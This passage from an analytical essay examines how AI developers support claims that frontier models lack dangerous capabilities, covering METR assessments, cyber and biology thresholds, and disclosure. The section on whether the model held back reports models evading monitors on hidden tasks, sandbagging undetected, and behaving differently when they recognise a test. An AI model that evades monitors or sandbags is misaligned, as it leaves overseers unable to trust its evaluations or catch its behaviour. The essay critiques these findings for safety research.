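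METR also states that it did not check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. It used one more source, which it could not disclose, to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Outsiders therefore can't examine some of the evidence that bears directly on the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment, but this doesn't mean that METR verified that assessment.

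METR (2026) was "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought full automation unlikely. Its observations dated from 23 September, more than six weeks before Anthropic published them in November. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR recommends a more recent assessment, for which it had much more internal information.

That newer assessment made the absence claim harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on seeing no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. To support a claim of absence, the top of the plausible range has to be below that threshold, but METR's central estimate was only slightly below it and the top of its range was above it.

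Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion for Mythos 5.2, but METR and Anthropic may have measured different things. Under the July 2026 clarification of Anthropic's policy, a steady overall pace of progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if it would be much slower without AI. If METR compared current progress with progress without AI, its estimate and Anthropic's claim could both be correct. Readers could then infer less from Anthropic's claim about how powerful the models are than many would assume.

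### Cyber thresholds that do not line up

The developers also use different thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not claim that the model lacks the highest level of hacking capability, because OpenAI rates the model Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

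Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers. The upper tier requires a model to run whole operations on its own, develop new offensive methods and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic says the model is getting closer to that tier and completing more tasks autonomously, but that the company has "yet to see novel offensive capability". Because this describes only what testers observed, its weight as evidence depends on whether their tests gave the model a chance to invent something new.

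At least one of those tests, ExploitBench, can reveal partial progress because it scores 16 steps, from triggering a crash to taking control. It covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser.

In a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google DeepMind says that the model has reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, which puts it inside the company's safety margin. The company continues to apply safeguards, which is appropriate because the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is weakest this close to the critical level.

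Google's account of how it tested its models is spread across several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's known limitations and the approach to evaluating content safety. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers four areas of severe risk: chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The other two companies' cards date from 2026, so differences between them and this report partly reflect the more capable models they cover.

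Reports on biological and chemical weapons are also hard to compare. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that evaluations differ in the threats they include, their baselines, their scoring methods, their decision rules and their definitions of a non-expert. For example, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, while OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices. The same model could therefore be below one threshold and above the other without either company making a mistake.

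The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the companies' biology tests. OpenAI's entry includes practical laboratory troubleshooting, outside testing by the biosecurity group SecureBio, comparisons with experts, and elicitation details such as maximum verbosity. But asking for long answers is a minor part of elicitation, and reporting it doesn't show whether the testers tried other scaffolds, larger budgets or fine-tuning, which can change the result far more.

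### How doubt changed the decisions

| Model and danger | The developer's conclusion | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biological weapons | No definitive evidence of High capability | Precautionary approach |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, new weapons (CB-2) | Below the threshold, with some uncertainty | Extra limits on dual-use biology |
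| Claude Mythos 5.1, cyberattacks | In the lower tier, but closer to the upper one | Extra blocks on offensive uses |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyberattacks | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level | Safeguards continued |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Critical | Stricter safeguards, including inside OpenAI |

Adding safeguards is a sensible response to doubt and probably prevents more harm than rewording the conclusion. An accurate claim about the capability is still necessary because safeguards don't restrict every user equally. Anthropic gives vetted users of Mythos 5.1 looser safeguards, and filters on a company's service can't stop someone who has stolen the weights.

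In one evaluation, Mythos 5.1 without its safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. These criticisms are fair, but developers who discount a high score because a test is unrealistic should also discount a low score on it. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, an inconclusive result would also lead to precautions.

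Doubt led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company made the change after models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This adds a safety margin to a verbal rating, allowing for the chance that the argument as a whole has an undiscovered flaw that assessing each premise separately would miss.

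### Whether the model held back

The same Risk Report relies heavily on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to take harmful actions without oversight detecting them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which breaks down the argument, describes this as the most important claim. Yet Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models' covert capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Both doubts concern premise 5, that the model did not hide its ability.

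The next model, Mythos 5.1, gave some reason for concern. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Anthropic found that it succeeded 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings after similar work on its prompts, but against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had improved the monitor. The improved monitor supports a claim about what the model could do under current oversight, but the model's underlying skill had increased.

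OpenAI went further and tested its own monitors by pushing Astra to evade them. It found that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on evaluations, without being detected. This works like a positive control for the monitors, since the testers knew the model was sandbagging and the monitors missed it. If these monitors detect no sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from cases where it told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra sandbags on its own.

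In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour. For example, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% would halve the flags with no change in behaviour. An actual improvement is quite plausible, because Astra had no instruction to hide anything in the simulation and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that it is better aligned. Readers could separate the two explanations if they had the monitor's detection rate for each model.

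Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". On 22 September, it corrected Astra's results on a set of medical conversations because it had misconfigured the test. There is no sign that this error affected a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a similar mistake in one could produce a null result that looked normal.

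In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that its monitoring of the model in internal use found no sandbagging. Anthropic also describes the model as one of the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Readers therefore can't judge how reassuring the finding is without knowing how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging if it occurred.

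Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activations. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticises Anthropic's system card for barely estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

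These audits look for bad behaviour, so the 43% doesn't show how often the model hid skills in capability tests. A developer could measure hidden skills more directly by removing the cues that make a biology or hacking exercise look like a test and comparing the scores. If the model did better without the cues, the difference would be a first estimate of how much the original result understated its ability.

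### What developers hold back and what they could publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it removed text that could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Keeping test material private can also prevent later models from learning it in training. Anthropic is confident that Mythos 5.1 had not seen the answers to the RNA and virus-shell tasks because nobody had published the sequences or the objectives.

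These reasons don't explain everything that is missing. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that companies often reveal very little about their biology tests, and argues that dangerous information is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat scenario and how the testers chose their samples. A company can describe much of this without giving anyone a recipe:

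| What developers may need to withhold | What they could publish instead |
| --- | --- |
| The tasks and their answers | The number of tasks in each family, attempts at each task, and experts' results on them |
| Transcripts of attempts | How many failures came from refusals, broken tools, exhausted budgets or wrong answers |
| Prompts and scaffolds | Hours of elicitation work, tokens and cost per attempt, scores at several budgets, and whether testers tried fine-tuning |
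| How a hidden skill escapes detection | The number of positive controls and how many the evaluation found |
| Internal measures of research progress | The threshold, a range for the estimate, and whether an outside evaluator agrees |

Developers already publish some of these figures. Anthropic gives the number of attempts and the token budget for the RNA task. OpenAI reports 95% intervals for some tests of whether people can trick the model into giving harmful help, and plots how well the model resists as attackers make more attempts. A similar graph of performance on a hacking or biology test against computing budget would show whether performance was still rising when the testers stopped.

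Some evidence will have to stay private, but outside evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. They examined Mythos 5.1's biology tests less than its AI research skills. *Review of the CB risk determination* found no sign that Anthropic had disclosed an independent assessment of the CB-2 claim, although SecureBio had similarly reviewed a recent Risk Report. An evaluator with access to the experts' full ratings and comments could at least publish how many experts there were, how much they disagreed and whether the weaknesses they described justified the conclusion.
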